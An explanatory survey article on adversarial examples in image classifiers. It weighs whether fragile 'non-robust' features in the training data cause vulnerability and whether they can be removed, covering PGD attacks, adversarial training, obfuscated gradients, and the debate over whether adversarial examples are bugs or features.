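# Adversarial features in training data: whether they can be found and removed

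## What are adversarial features, and where could they be removed?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-studied cases, which involve photographs, a neural network labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly, although a person sees no difference. Researchers have proposed many explanations, including the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and overfitting to too few examples. Another explanation puts part of the cause in the training data. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can erase or reverse, and a model trained only for accuracy, as is standard, will use them. These patterns are loosely called "adversarial features". If this explanation is right, removing them from the data or the model should make the model harder to fool.

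### Attacks, and training against them

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to this list, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ. The change a given ε allows depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps.

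Three data sets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet regroups part of the much larger ImageNet photograph collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs access to the model's parameters θ and a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the true label y. The search runs like this:

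1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixel values, which is the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest.
3. Take a step of size α. Under ℓ∞ every value moves by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient; under ℓ2 the whole image moves a distance α along the gradient.
4. If the step has left the budget, return to the nearest allowed point.
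5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times and keep the last image.

For the ℓ∞ case, with Π standing for the return to the budget, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. They also turned it into a method of training. Standard training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss on the data as given, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[L(\theta,x,y)]$. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after the worst allowed change:

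$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The training program runs a new PGD attack on each batch of images and updates the parameters on the attacked versions, so each update takes several times as much computation as a standard one.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with both standard and adversarial training. The standard model had 95.25% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 4.49% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and zero at 0.5. The adversarially trained model had 90.83% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 82.48% at 0.25 and 70.90% at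 0.5.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is any function f that turns an input into a single number. How furry the animal in a picture looks could be one, and so could the strength of some faint texture that nobody has a word for. They state their definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and shift and rescale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

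$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

that is, if it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma,$$

where Δ(x) is the set of changes that the budget allows and the infimum picks the most damaging change for each input. A useful non-robust feature meets the condition for usefulness and fails the condition for robustness at every γ, zero included. It helps on clean images, and an attacker can break or reverse its link to the label.

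In a deep network, the features are the activations of the last hidden layer, called the representation. Each activation is a function of the image, and the network predicts the class from weighted sums of these activations. Standard training favors activations only for their usefulness. The adversarial loss also accounts for what an attacker could do with them, so it penalizes relying on fragile activations.

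What makes a feature fragile is easiest to see when it is linear, a weighted sum a·x of the input values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that robust usefulness then splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The numerator measures how far the attacker can move a·x per unit of budget (for an ℓ∞ budget, this is the sum of the absolute values of the weights). The denominator is the standard deviation of a·x over the data. So a pattern is fragile when a small perturbation can change it much more than it normally varies across natural images, no matter how well it predicts the label.

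Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label can count as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive value comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their framework allows this but replied that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results. The flaw matters for feature removal because deleting such a mixture would also delete the robust, useful feature in it.

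### A two-feature example

A made-up example with two inputs shows what removing adversarial features can and cannot do. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Input $x_1$ equals $y$ 90% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Input $x_2$ always equals $0.1y$. The attacker can change each input by at most 0.2.

By the definitions above, $x_1$ has usefulness 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attack of size 0.2 lowers this to 0.6, so $x_1$ is robust. Rescaled to variance one, $x_2$ equals the label, so its usefulness is 1, the maximum. The rescaling also magnifies the attack tenfold, to 2, which leaves a robust usefulness of −1.

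The maximum-margin linear classifier separates the classes with the widest possible gap. Its weights must satisfy $w_1 + 0.1w_2 \ge 1$ where $x_1$ agrees with the label and $-w_1 + 0.1w_2 \ge 1$ where it disagrees. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (0, 10), so the classifier ignores $x_1$. Its clean accuracy is 100%, but its robust accuracy is 0% because the attacker can always turn 0.1y into −0.1y.

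Deleting $x_2$ from the data forces the new classifier to rely on $x_1$, and clean and robust accuracy both become 90%. Relabelling the 10% of cases in which $x_1$ and y disagree, so that the label follows $x_1$, gives the same accuracies against the original labels without changing the inputs. The conditions become $w_1 + 0.1w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_1 - 0.1w_2 \ge 1$, and the weights are (1, 0). Dropping those cases instead gives weights of about (0.99, 0.10), and both accuracies are still 90%.

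| Intervention | Weights on ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 10) | 100% | 0% |
| Delete $x_2$, retrain | $x_1$ only | 90% | 90% |
| Relabel the 10%, retrain | (1, 0) | 90% | 90% |
| Drop the 10%, retrain | (0.99, 0.10) | 90% | 90% |
| Set the weight on $x_2$ to zero, no retraining | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

No method could beat 90% robust accuracy here, because the attacker can always move $x_2$ to zero, leaving only $x_1$ to classify by. Clean accuracy falls by ten points because the classifier gives up $x_2$, which was a perfect signal when nobody interfered with it. If the original labels were right, relabelling repairs the classifier by training it on wrong ones. If they were annotators' mistakes and $x_1$ shows the true class, the repaired classifier is always right, and its apparent errors come from mistakes in the test labels.

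### Three places to intervene

Each row of the table covers one place where someone could try to remove adversarial features from real image classifiers. They could change the training images so that the fragile patterns are gone or no longer predict anything. They could also correct labels or leave out the images that push a model towards fragile patterns. Finally, they could change the trained model's weights or activations directly.

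"After training" can therefore mean two things. A researcher can use a trained model to find what to clean in the data, then train a fresh model on the result. Or the researcher can leave the data alone and edit the trained model without retraining it. The last row of the table shows why the difference matters. Setting the weight on $x_2$ to zero removes the fragile feature completely, but the classifier had never learned to use the robust feature, $x_1$, so it can only guess. Retraining gives a model the chance to learn to use $x_1$. A real network normally has some weight on robust features too, so editing need not fail this badly, but an edited network still relies on what it has already learned.

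Cleaning the data has an attraction that goes beyond the single model. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, write the aim as the adversarial-training problem with the training set $\mathcal{D}$ in the place of the parameters:

$$\inf_{\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta;\mathcal{D}), y)\right].$$

If a data set solved this, anyone could use it to train any network in the ordinary way, without the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

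### What would count as success

Adversarial training is the benchmark for other defences. In the two-feature case, it puts no weight on $x_2$ because any such weight lowers the score under attack, so it reaches the same 90% without anyone having to identify the fragile input. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade in which researchers proposed defences and others broke them. It still counts adversarial training as empirically robust, though the method scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of attack, and lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

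A removal method succeeds if its robust accuracy comes close to that of adversarial training under a strong attack designed with the method in mind, and if the loss of clean accuracy is tolerable. There is no agreed threshold for a tolerable loss, but the 4.4 points lost to adversarial training in the ResNet-50 comparison are a reasonable reference. The comparison should also use the same perturbation budget and architecture, because robust accuracy varies a great deal with both. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% robust accuracy in 2017. Four networks of different design that Tsilivis and colleagues trained adversarially at the same budget had between 18.95% and 35.35%. The leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, is a WideResNet-94-16, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). That network is far larger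 than a ResNet-50.

Most claims have failed on the requirement about the attack. Robust accuracy is measured only against the attacks somebody tried, so it is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. When an attack is weak without anyone noticing, the most common reason is that the model's gradients don't guide it towards adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

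Thermometer encoding, one of the six, replaces each brightness value with a string of ones and zeros, an operation with no usable gradient. Its developers measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues left the encoding unchanged but used a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%. The encoding had scored 80% when combined with adversarial training, but the combination scored 30% under the new attack, less than adversarial training achieves alone.

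A model with no unusual component can also have gradients that are useless to an attack. Multiplying the weights of the two-feature classifier, (0, 10), by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, so its robust accuracy is still 0%. But the classifier is now so confident that the cross-entropy loss and its gradient round to exactly zero on a computer. PGD started from the original input therefore does not move, and the measured robust accuracy is 100%. An attack on the raw score would succeed in one step. Random guessing would also work, since a quarter of the random changes within the budget flip the answer.

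Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients: random search succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attacker without access to the model beats one with access, allowing larger changes to the image does not help the attack, and allowing unlimited changes still does not make the attack succeed on every image. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence against obfuscation than many researchers took it to be. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case and cannot serve as a conclusive test.

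The field instead asks for an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence and limited only by the stated budget and access. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to break thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their developers had tested adaptively. Often the original testers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The closest thing to a standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, at least one of which uses no gradients. RobustBench scores its entries with it (*VanillaBench*, 2026). Passing AutoAttack is a minimum requirement, so failing it is enough to reject a defence.

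Changing the training data can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Tsilivis and colleagues optimised the CIFAR-10 training images for robustness and then trained ordinary networks on them. A small convolutional network kept 67.03% accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255, about twice the 31.49% of the same network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack its accuracy fell to 0.00%, while the adversarially trained network kept 26.18%. When AutoAttack's four attacks were run separately, the one that maximises the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 66.33%, while each of the other three reduced it to 0.03% or less. The network had become extremely confident on nearly every test image, and its gradients had vanished around the ones it classified correctly, much as in the rescaled two-feature classifier. Researchers had previously traced hidden gradients mostly to unusual components in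 the model, but here the training data alone caused them. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same fault in models trained on the rewritten images of Ilyas and colleagues.

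## Do adversarial examples come from the data or from faults in the model?

Cleaning the training data can make a model more robust only if the data are part of the cause. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe two possibilities. An attack may exploit a quirk of one trained network by changing an image in a direction that sharply changes the network's output but doesn't help to tell real images apart. Such an adversarial example is a bug, and better training might remove it. Or the attack may alter a pattern that helps to classify new images, in which case even a network without bugs would be vulnerable. Both kinds exist, but experiments since 2019 suggest that standard attacks with the usual limits on perturbation size mostly alter patterns from the data, and that an attacker who wants a bug can find one for almost any image.

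### Learning from images with the wrong labels

If attacks alter useful patterns, a network should be able to learn the classes from the alterations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with training sets in which the labels look wrong to a person and only the perturbations point to the right answer. For CIFAR-10 they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images in the standard way.
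2. For each training image x with label y, choose a target class t.
3. Run PGD towards t for 100 steps within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. This version lowers the loss for the target class, where the usual one raises the loss for the true class:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', t).$$

4. Store the altered image with t as its label.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the standard way, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

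They chose the target class t in two ways. For the random-target set, they drew t from all the classes with equal probability. For the shifted set, they always took the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog", every horse "ship", and every truck, the last class, "airplane". They built the same two sets from Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
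|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks did far better, although the shifted set contained no image whose label a person would accept. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set built by other researchers, the network trained on the random-target set scored 55% and the one trained on the shifted set scored 44%, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of the usual test images. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it are dogs. If each of those classes contributes equally many test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled set would train a network to do that, though, because at most about a ninth of the labels are "dog".

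The two-feature example shows why a bug could not produce this result. The classifier in that example relied on $x_2$, which always equals 0.1y. Shifting the labels gives each case the label t = −y, and the attack moves $x_2$ from 0.1y to 0.1t. A new classifier trained on these cases puts its weight on $x_2$ again, and it classifies all unaltered data correctly. If $x_2$ were instead zero in all natural data and the first classifier had a large weight on it by accident, the attack would push $x_2$ to 0.2t, and the new classifier would again learn to rely on it. But it would do no better than chance on natural data, where $x_2$ is always zero.

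Nakkiran (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that the result also has a practical risk. Because the network learns the pairing of perturbation and label, an attacker can do damage while leaving every label correct. If someone perturbs each training image towards the next class and keeps its true label, a network trained on these images should tend to predict the class before the true one, such as "bird" for a cat or "deer" for a dog. Based on figures from Ilyas and colleagues, this would happen on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, after changes to the training set that nobody would notice.

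### Do robust features leak into the perturbations?

The random-target set has a weakness, because a perturbation can push a robust feature slightly towards the target class, and a network may be able to learn from that. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature f that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker cannot change it enough to turn a cat into a dog. When the target labels are assigned at random, the feature's correlation with them is zero. If the label t is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", the attack adds 0.1t to the feature in each image, which raises the correlation to 0.1. This correlation is small but has the right sign, so a network that learns from it will classify unaltered cats and dogs correctly.

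In the shifted set, the same feature misleads the network. Every cat now has the label "dog", so f starts at −t, and the attack only raises it to −0.9t. A network that learned from f would get every unaltered image wrong. Any accuracy on the original test set must therefore come from features that the perturbation did reverse, despite robust features that point to the wrong class throughout training. This makes the shifted set the stronger test, even though its score is lower.

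In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features leak into the relabelled sets. He took the ten linear features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class, and verified analytically that they are robust to changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on each relabelled set using only these ten features. Test accuracy was 23.5% with the random-target set and 6.81% with the shifted set, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing.

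Goh compares these figures with total accuracies of 88% and 44%. But the 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and his features come from CIFAR-10, where the total for the random-target set was 63.3%. The accuracy from robust features alone is about a quarter of 88%, but more than a third of the correct CIFAR-10 total. Goh says this is a weak lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might reveal a larger leak. He found no leak in the shifted set, and thinks non-robust features plausibly produced most of its accuracy.

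A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. They rebuilt both sets using an adversarially trained network in step 1, whose perturbations should contain few fragile patterns. Test accuracy fell to 25.2% for the random-target set, close to Goh's figure, and to 5.8% for the shifted set. They also scored the networks trained on shifted sets against shifted test labels, where calling a dog a "frog" counts as correct. The control network scored 65.5%, so it had learned what a person would learn from such a set. The network from the original experiment scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels, against 43.7% on the true labels, so it relied more on the faint pattern than on the visible dog, even though every "frog" in its training set was plainly a dog.

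### Is the new network copying the old one?

Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that such a result does not need perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set.

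Wallace ran a further experiment with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. He used a network that read the digits with 99.1% accuracy to label pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST set, so that a dress might be labelled "8". He then trained a new network on only these labelled clothes. It read real digits with 91.04% accuracy, and with 94.5% when he rescaled the clothes to match the pixel statistics of the digits. He concluded that all these experiments are cases of distillation, in which a second network learns to behave like a first one from its outputs. On this view, the relabelled sets contain information about the first network, and the second network recovers it.

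Engstrom and colleagues accept most of this but deny that it competes with their explanation. The effect also appears when the new network has a different design from the old one, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the old one's weights. It can, however, recover the features that the old network used. For example, a half-trained network may connect green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". The new network learns the same connection, which helps on the test set because it holds for many real frogs. Copying the old network's features would not help on new images unless those features were useful there.

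This reply is convincing as far as test accuracy goes, and a difference between the two set-ups strengthens it. In Wallace's data the old network chose the labels, so each label carries information about the unaltered image. Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels at random or by a rule, without using the network, so everything useful that the new network learned had to come through the perturbation. Wallace also showed that perturbations can pass on useless information. He trained a small network to memorise random labels for 32 random points in a plane, then trained a second network on adversarial examples of the first. The second network got 23 of the 32 original points right. But the first network had memorised those same points, and random labels contain no pattern that would carry over to new ones, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks succeeded on images that neither network had seen.

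### How widely are the fragile features useful?

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only for networks that learn from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same patterns help networks that learn without labels. They used fragile images made by another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues, which changes an unrelated picture until a standard network's representation of it matches that of a given training image. The changed picture is then given the training image's label. They compared these images with the robustified data set, which is made by the same procedure with an adversarially trained network.

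Li and colleagues trained three kinds of self-supervised network on each set. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and measured its accuracy on the real test images. They divided this by the accuracy the same method reaches when it learns from the original images.

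For supervised learning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was similar with fragile features (0.914) and robust ones (0.880). The three self-supervised methods had much lower ratios with fragile features than with robust ones. Contrastive learning reached 0.433 with fragile features and 0.791 with robust ones, the diffusion model 0.512 and 0.831, and masked image modelling 0.307 and 0.896. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, their ratios with fragile features were between 0.074 and 0.141, compared with 0.645 for supervised learning. Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network, even when both were a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are not truly useful.

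The measurements are clear, but they don't fully support the conclusion. A fragile image looks like the unrelated picture it started from. Training without labels doesn't particularly favor representing the faint pattern over that picture, so the linear classifier gets little information about the pattern, whether or not the pattern predicts the class in real photographs. The supervised ratio of 0.914 shows that it does predict the class there. For anyone cleaning a data set, the more practical lesson is that fragile patterns found with a supervised classifier may differ from those a differently trained network depends on.

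Fragile features also occur in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images including tissue slides, CT slices and chest X-rays. For every image that a standard network classified correctly, they drew a random target class and ran PGD towards it for 100 steps at ℓ∞ 4/255. A new network trained on the resulting images reached 59.24% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes, so that common ones do not dominate) on the tissue slides of PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so some of this accuracy may be leakage of the kind that Goh measured.

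For robust features, they used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. On PathMNIST, the TRADES network had 76.08% accuracy, compared with 88.55% for a standard network that could use all features. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the figures were 72.60% and 82.90%. Across the five sets, giving up fragile features lowered accuracy by between 2 and 12 points. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, the TRADES networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the standard networks and those trained on fragile features alone kept almost none.

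The difference in accuracy usually reverses when the images are degraded. Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images with noise, blur, altered contrast and similar faults. The standard network's accuracy fell to 24.89% on PathMNIST and 27.72% on OctMNIST, while the TRADES network's was 45.78% and 60.90%. PneumoniaMNIST was the only dataset on which the TRADES network was not more accurate. The faults were artificial, the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and none of the networks had trained on such faults. Training on them might have narrowed the gap. Still, the results suggest that what makes a feature easy to attack often makes it unreliable under more ordinary changes to the image too.

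In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) found fragile features that were not useful. They used three small pretrained networks to build detectors that separate drones from everything else, then repeated the random-target experiment and tested the new detectors on perturbed images made in the same way. The detectors were almost perfect with two of the networks but did no better than chance with the third, EfficientNetB0, so this detector seems to have been vulnerable through features that did not help it. The comparison with Ilyas and colleagues is loose, however, because the drone detectors resisted the usual small perturbations. The attacks in question changed colour values by up to a quarter or a half of the brightness range, which anyone would see.

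### Attacks that carry no features

Nakkiran showed directly that bugs exist as well. His attack searches for an image that fools one network and leaves other networks unaffected. Besides the network f under attack it uses ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, which he trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Each step lowers the loss of f for the target class t and, at the same time, the average loss of the other ten for the true class y:

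$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k - \alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f, x^k, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla_x L(f_i, x^k, y)\right]\right)\right).$$

A pattern that really belongs to the target class should affect all eleven networks, and the second term then removes it, leaving only patterns that fool f alone. Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained network outside the ten, and counted a transfer when this network also predicted the target class. He then built shifted sets with his attack and with PGD, and trained new networks on them. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2.

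| Attack | Fools f | Fools a fresh network | Test accuracy after training on the shifted set | Same, scored against shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the network it was made for almost as often as PGD did, but it hardly ever fooled another. A network trained on the resulting images learned to call dogs "frogs", as a person would, and learned nothing from the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues noted that this result also limits the distillation reading. The old network gives nearly all of these images their assigned labels too. If training on labels that agree with the old network were enough to recover it, the new network should have done so here.

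The second term may confound this result because it pushes the images towards the true class. The images may then carry extra signs of that class, which would lower test accuracy when the labels are shifted. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran the experiment with random targets as well as shifted labels. With random targets, extra signs of the true class are unrelated to the label. Training on Nakkiran's kind of image then gave 11.3% test accuracy, about chance, against 62.0% for images made with PGD. With shifted labels the figures were 7.8% and 33.4%. So these attacks do seem to produce images with almost no signs of the target class.

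Nakkiran's PGD results agree less closely with those of Ilyas and colleagues than the headline suggests. In their experiment, the network trained on the shifted set matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones. In his ℓ∞ version, the network matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4% of the time, and in his ℓ2 version it matched the true labels only slightly more often. He used larger budgets and 10 attack steps where they used 100, and either difference could matter. Every replication has found that networks can learn from fragile patterns, but how strongly they favour these patterns over visible ones evidently depends on how the researcher makes the images.

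Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful fragile features cause part of the vulnerability, not all of it, and that fixing bugs will therefore not end it. They also said they were not blaming the data set alone, since a pattern in the data does harm only if a network learns it, and some designs might not. Nakkiran's result also limits what data cleaning can achieve. An attack that uses nothing from the data may still work after every fragile pattern is removed, and his toy problem of black and white squares shows that a network can become fragile even when there is no fragile pattern to learn.

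### Why attacks transfer

Both sides agree that attacks on features should transfer between networks, because networks trained separately on the same kind of data tend to learn the same useful patterns, including fragile ones. An attack that exploits a bug in one network's weights should fool only that network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the shifted set made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of that design. The attacks succeeded more often against the designs that learned more from the shifted set. Engstrom and colleagues later added Nakkiran's images to the plot of these results. The images showed almost no transfer and almost no learning, and their point fell on the trend line.

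Five designs is a small sample, and a design that happens to resemble a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons. The agreement with Nakkiran's result is better evidence, because he deliberately stopped the examples from transferring, and networks could then no longer learn from the images. It also suggests that testing an adversarial example on other networks can indicate whether it comes from the data or from faults in the model.

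### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues built such a test. For a network under attack they trained four more with the same design and settings but different random starting weights, and averaged the class probabilities that the four gave. Call this average $\tilde f$. They compared $\tilde f$ on the original image x with $\tilde f$ on the adversarial one, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A network that is always very confident produces large distances and a hesitant one small distances, so they divided by the average distance between ordinary images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the two classes concerned:

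$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x), \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[JS\left(\tilde f(x_1), \tilde f(x_2)\right)\right]}.$$

A score of 1 means that the attack affected the other networks about as much as replacing the dog image with a real frog image would. A score near 0 means that the attack barely affected them, so it counts as a bug.

Crawford and colleagues ran PGD with 100 steps against a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and scored every successful attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of these attacks scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. On SVHN the share fell similarly, but at larger budgets, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. They infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, and that PGD attacks shift to altering features once the budget is large enough.

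The cut-off of 0.10 is strict. Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and $\tilde f$ usually gives the correct one a probability of 95%. If an attack lowers this to 90%, the score is about 0.096 and the attack counts as a bug. If it lowers it to 85%, the score is about 0.17 and the attack does not count, although the other networks still classify the image correctly with high confidence. So although only 0.2% of attacks count as bugs at 8/255, the remaining 99.8% do not necessarily all fool other networks. In Nakkiran's experiment at the same budget, only about half of the PGD attacks made a fresh network predict the target class. Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and feature attacks probably lie on a continuous scale.

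The score also assumes that networks with different starting weights share features but not faults. If every ResNet-50 had the same fault, an attack that exploited it would score high and look like a feature. The failure to learn from non-transferable images supports the assumption, and so does a further test. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial images and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary PGD images kept their target class 95.1% of the time, as they should if they contain real features of that class. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept their target class only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the true class.

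An attacker who looks for bugs can still find them at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images with almost no transfer. The shares describe only the attacks that PGD finds, and features of the data dominate the gradient that PGD follows. A defence that removed only the fragile features could therefore do better against ordinary PGD than against an attack designed to defeat it.

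Adversarial training helps against both kinds of adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 at 8/255, and it kept 78.8% accuracy under attacks at 5/255, compared with 0.7% for the standard network. Of the attacks that succeeded at 5/255, 42.8% scored below 0.10. That share fell to 3.5% only when the budget reached 32/255, so altering this network's features took far larger changes.

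### Flattening the loss removes bugs and leaves the features

If bugs are faults of a particular set of weights, a change in training that never touches the data should be able to reduce them. Crawford and colleagues noticed that the loss around a bug has the shape of a narrow pit. The network gives the target class at that exact image, but the loss rises steeply if the image changes a little in a random direction. Around ordinary images, and around attacks that alter features, the loss is much flatter. This led them to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change v applies to the weights w and not to the image:

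$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(w+v, x, y)\right].$$

Earlier researchers had found that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust to small perturbations without a loss of clean accuracy, and had suggested that it leads them to learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this suggestion on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, again under PGD with 100 steps:

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: attacks scoring below 0.10 | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: attacks scoring below 0.10 |
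|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

SAM cut the share of bugs by more than half at the three smaller budgets. On SVHN it almost eliminated them, reducing their share from 34.7% to 0.2% at 3/255. To see what had happened to the features, Crawford and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would alter them. They took the gradients from the four other networks, so that the search would follow shared patterns, and stopped when the network under test changed its answer. On CIFAR-10 this took an average ℓ∞ change of 0.013, or about three brightness steps, for both the standard and SAM networks, and 0.051, or about thirteen steps, for the adversarially trained network. The average ℓ2 change was 0.38 for each of the first two and 1.61 for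 the third.

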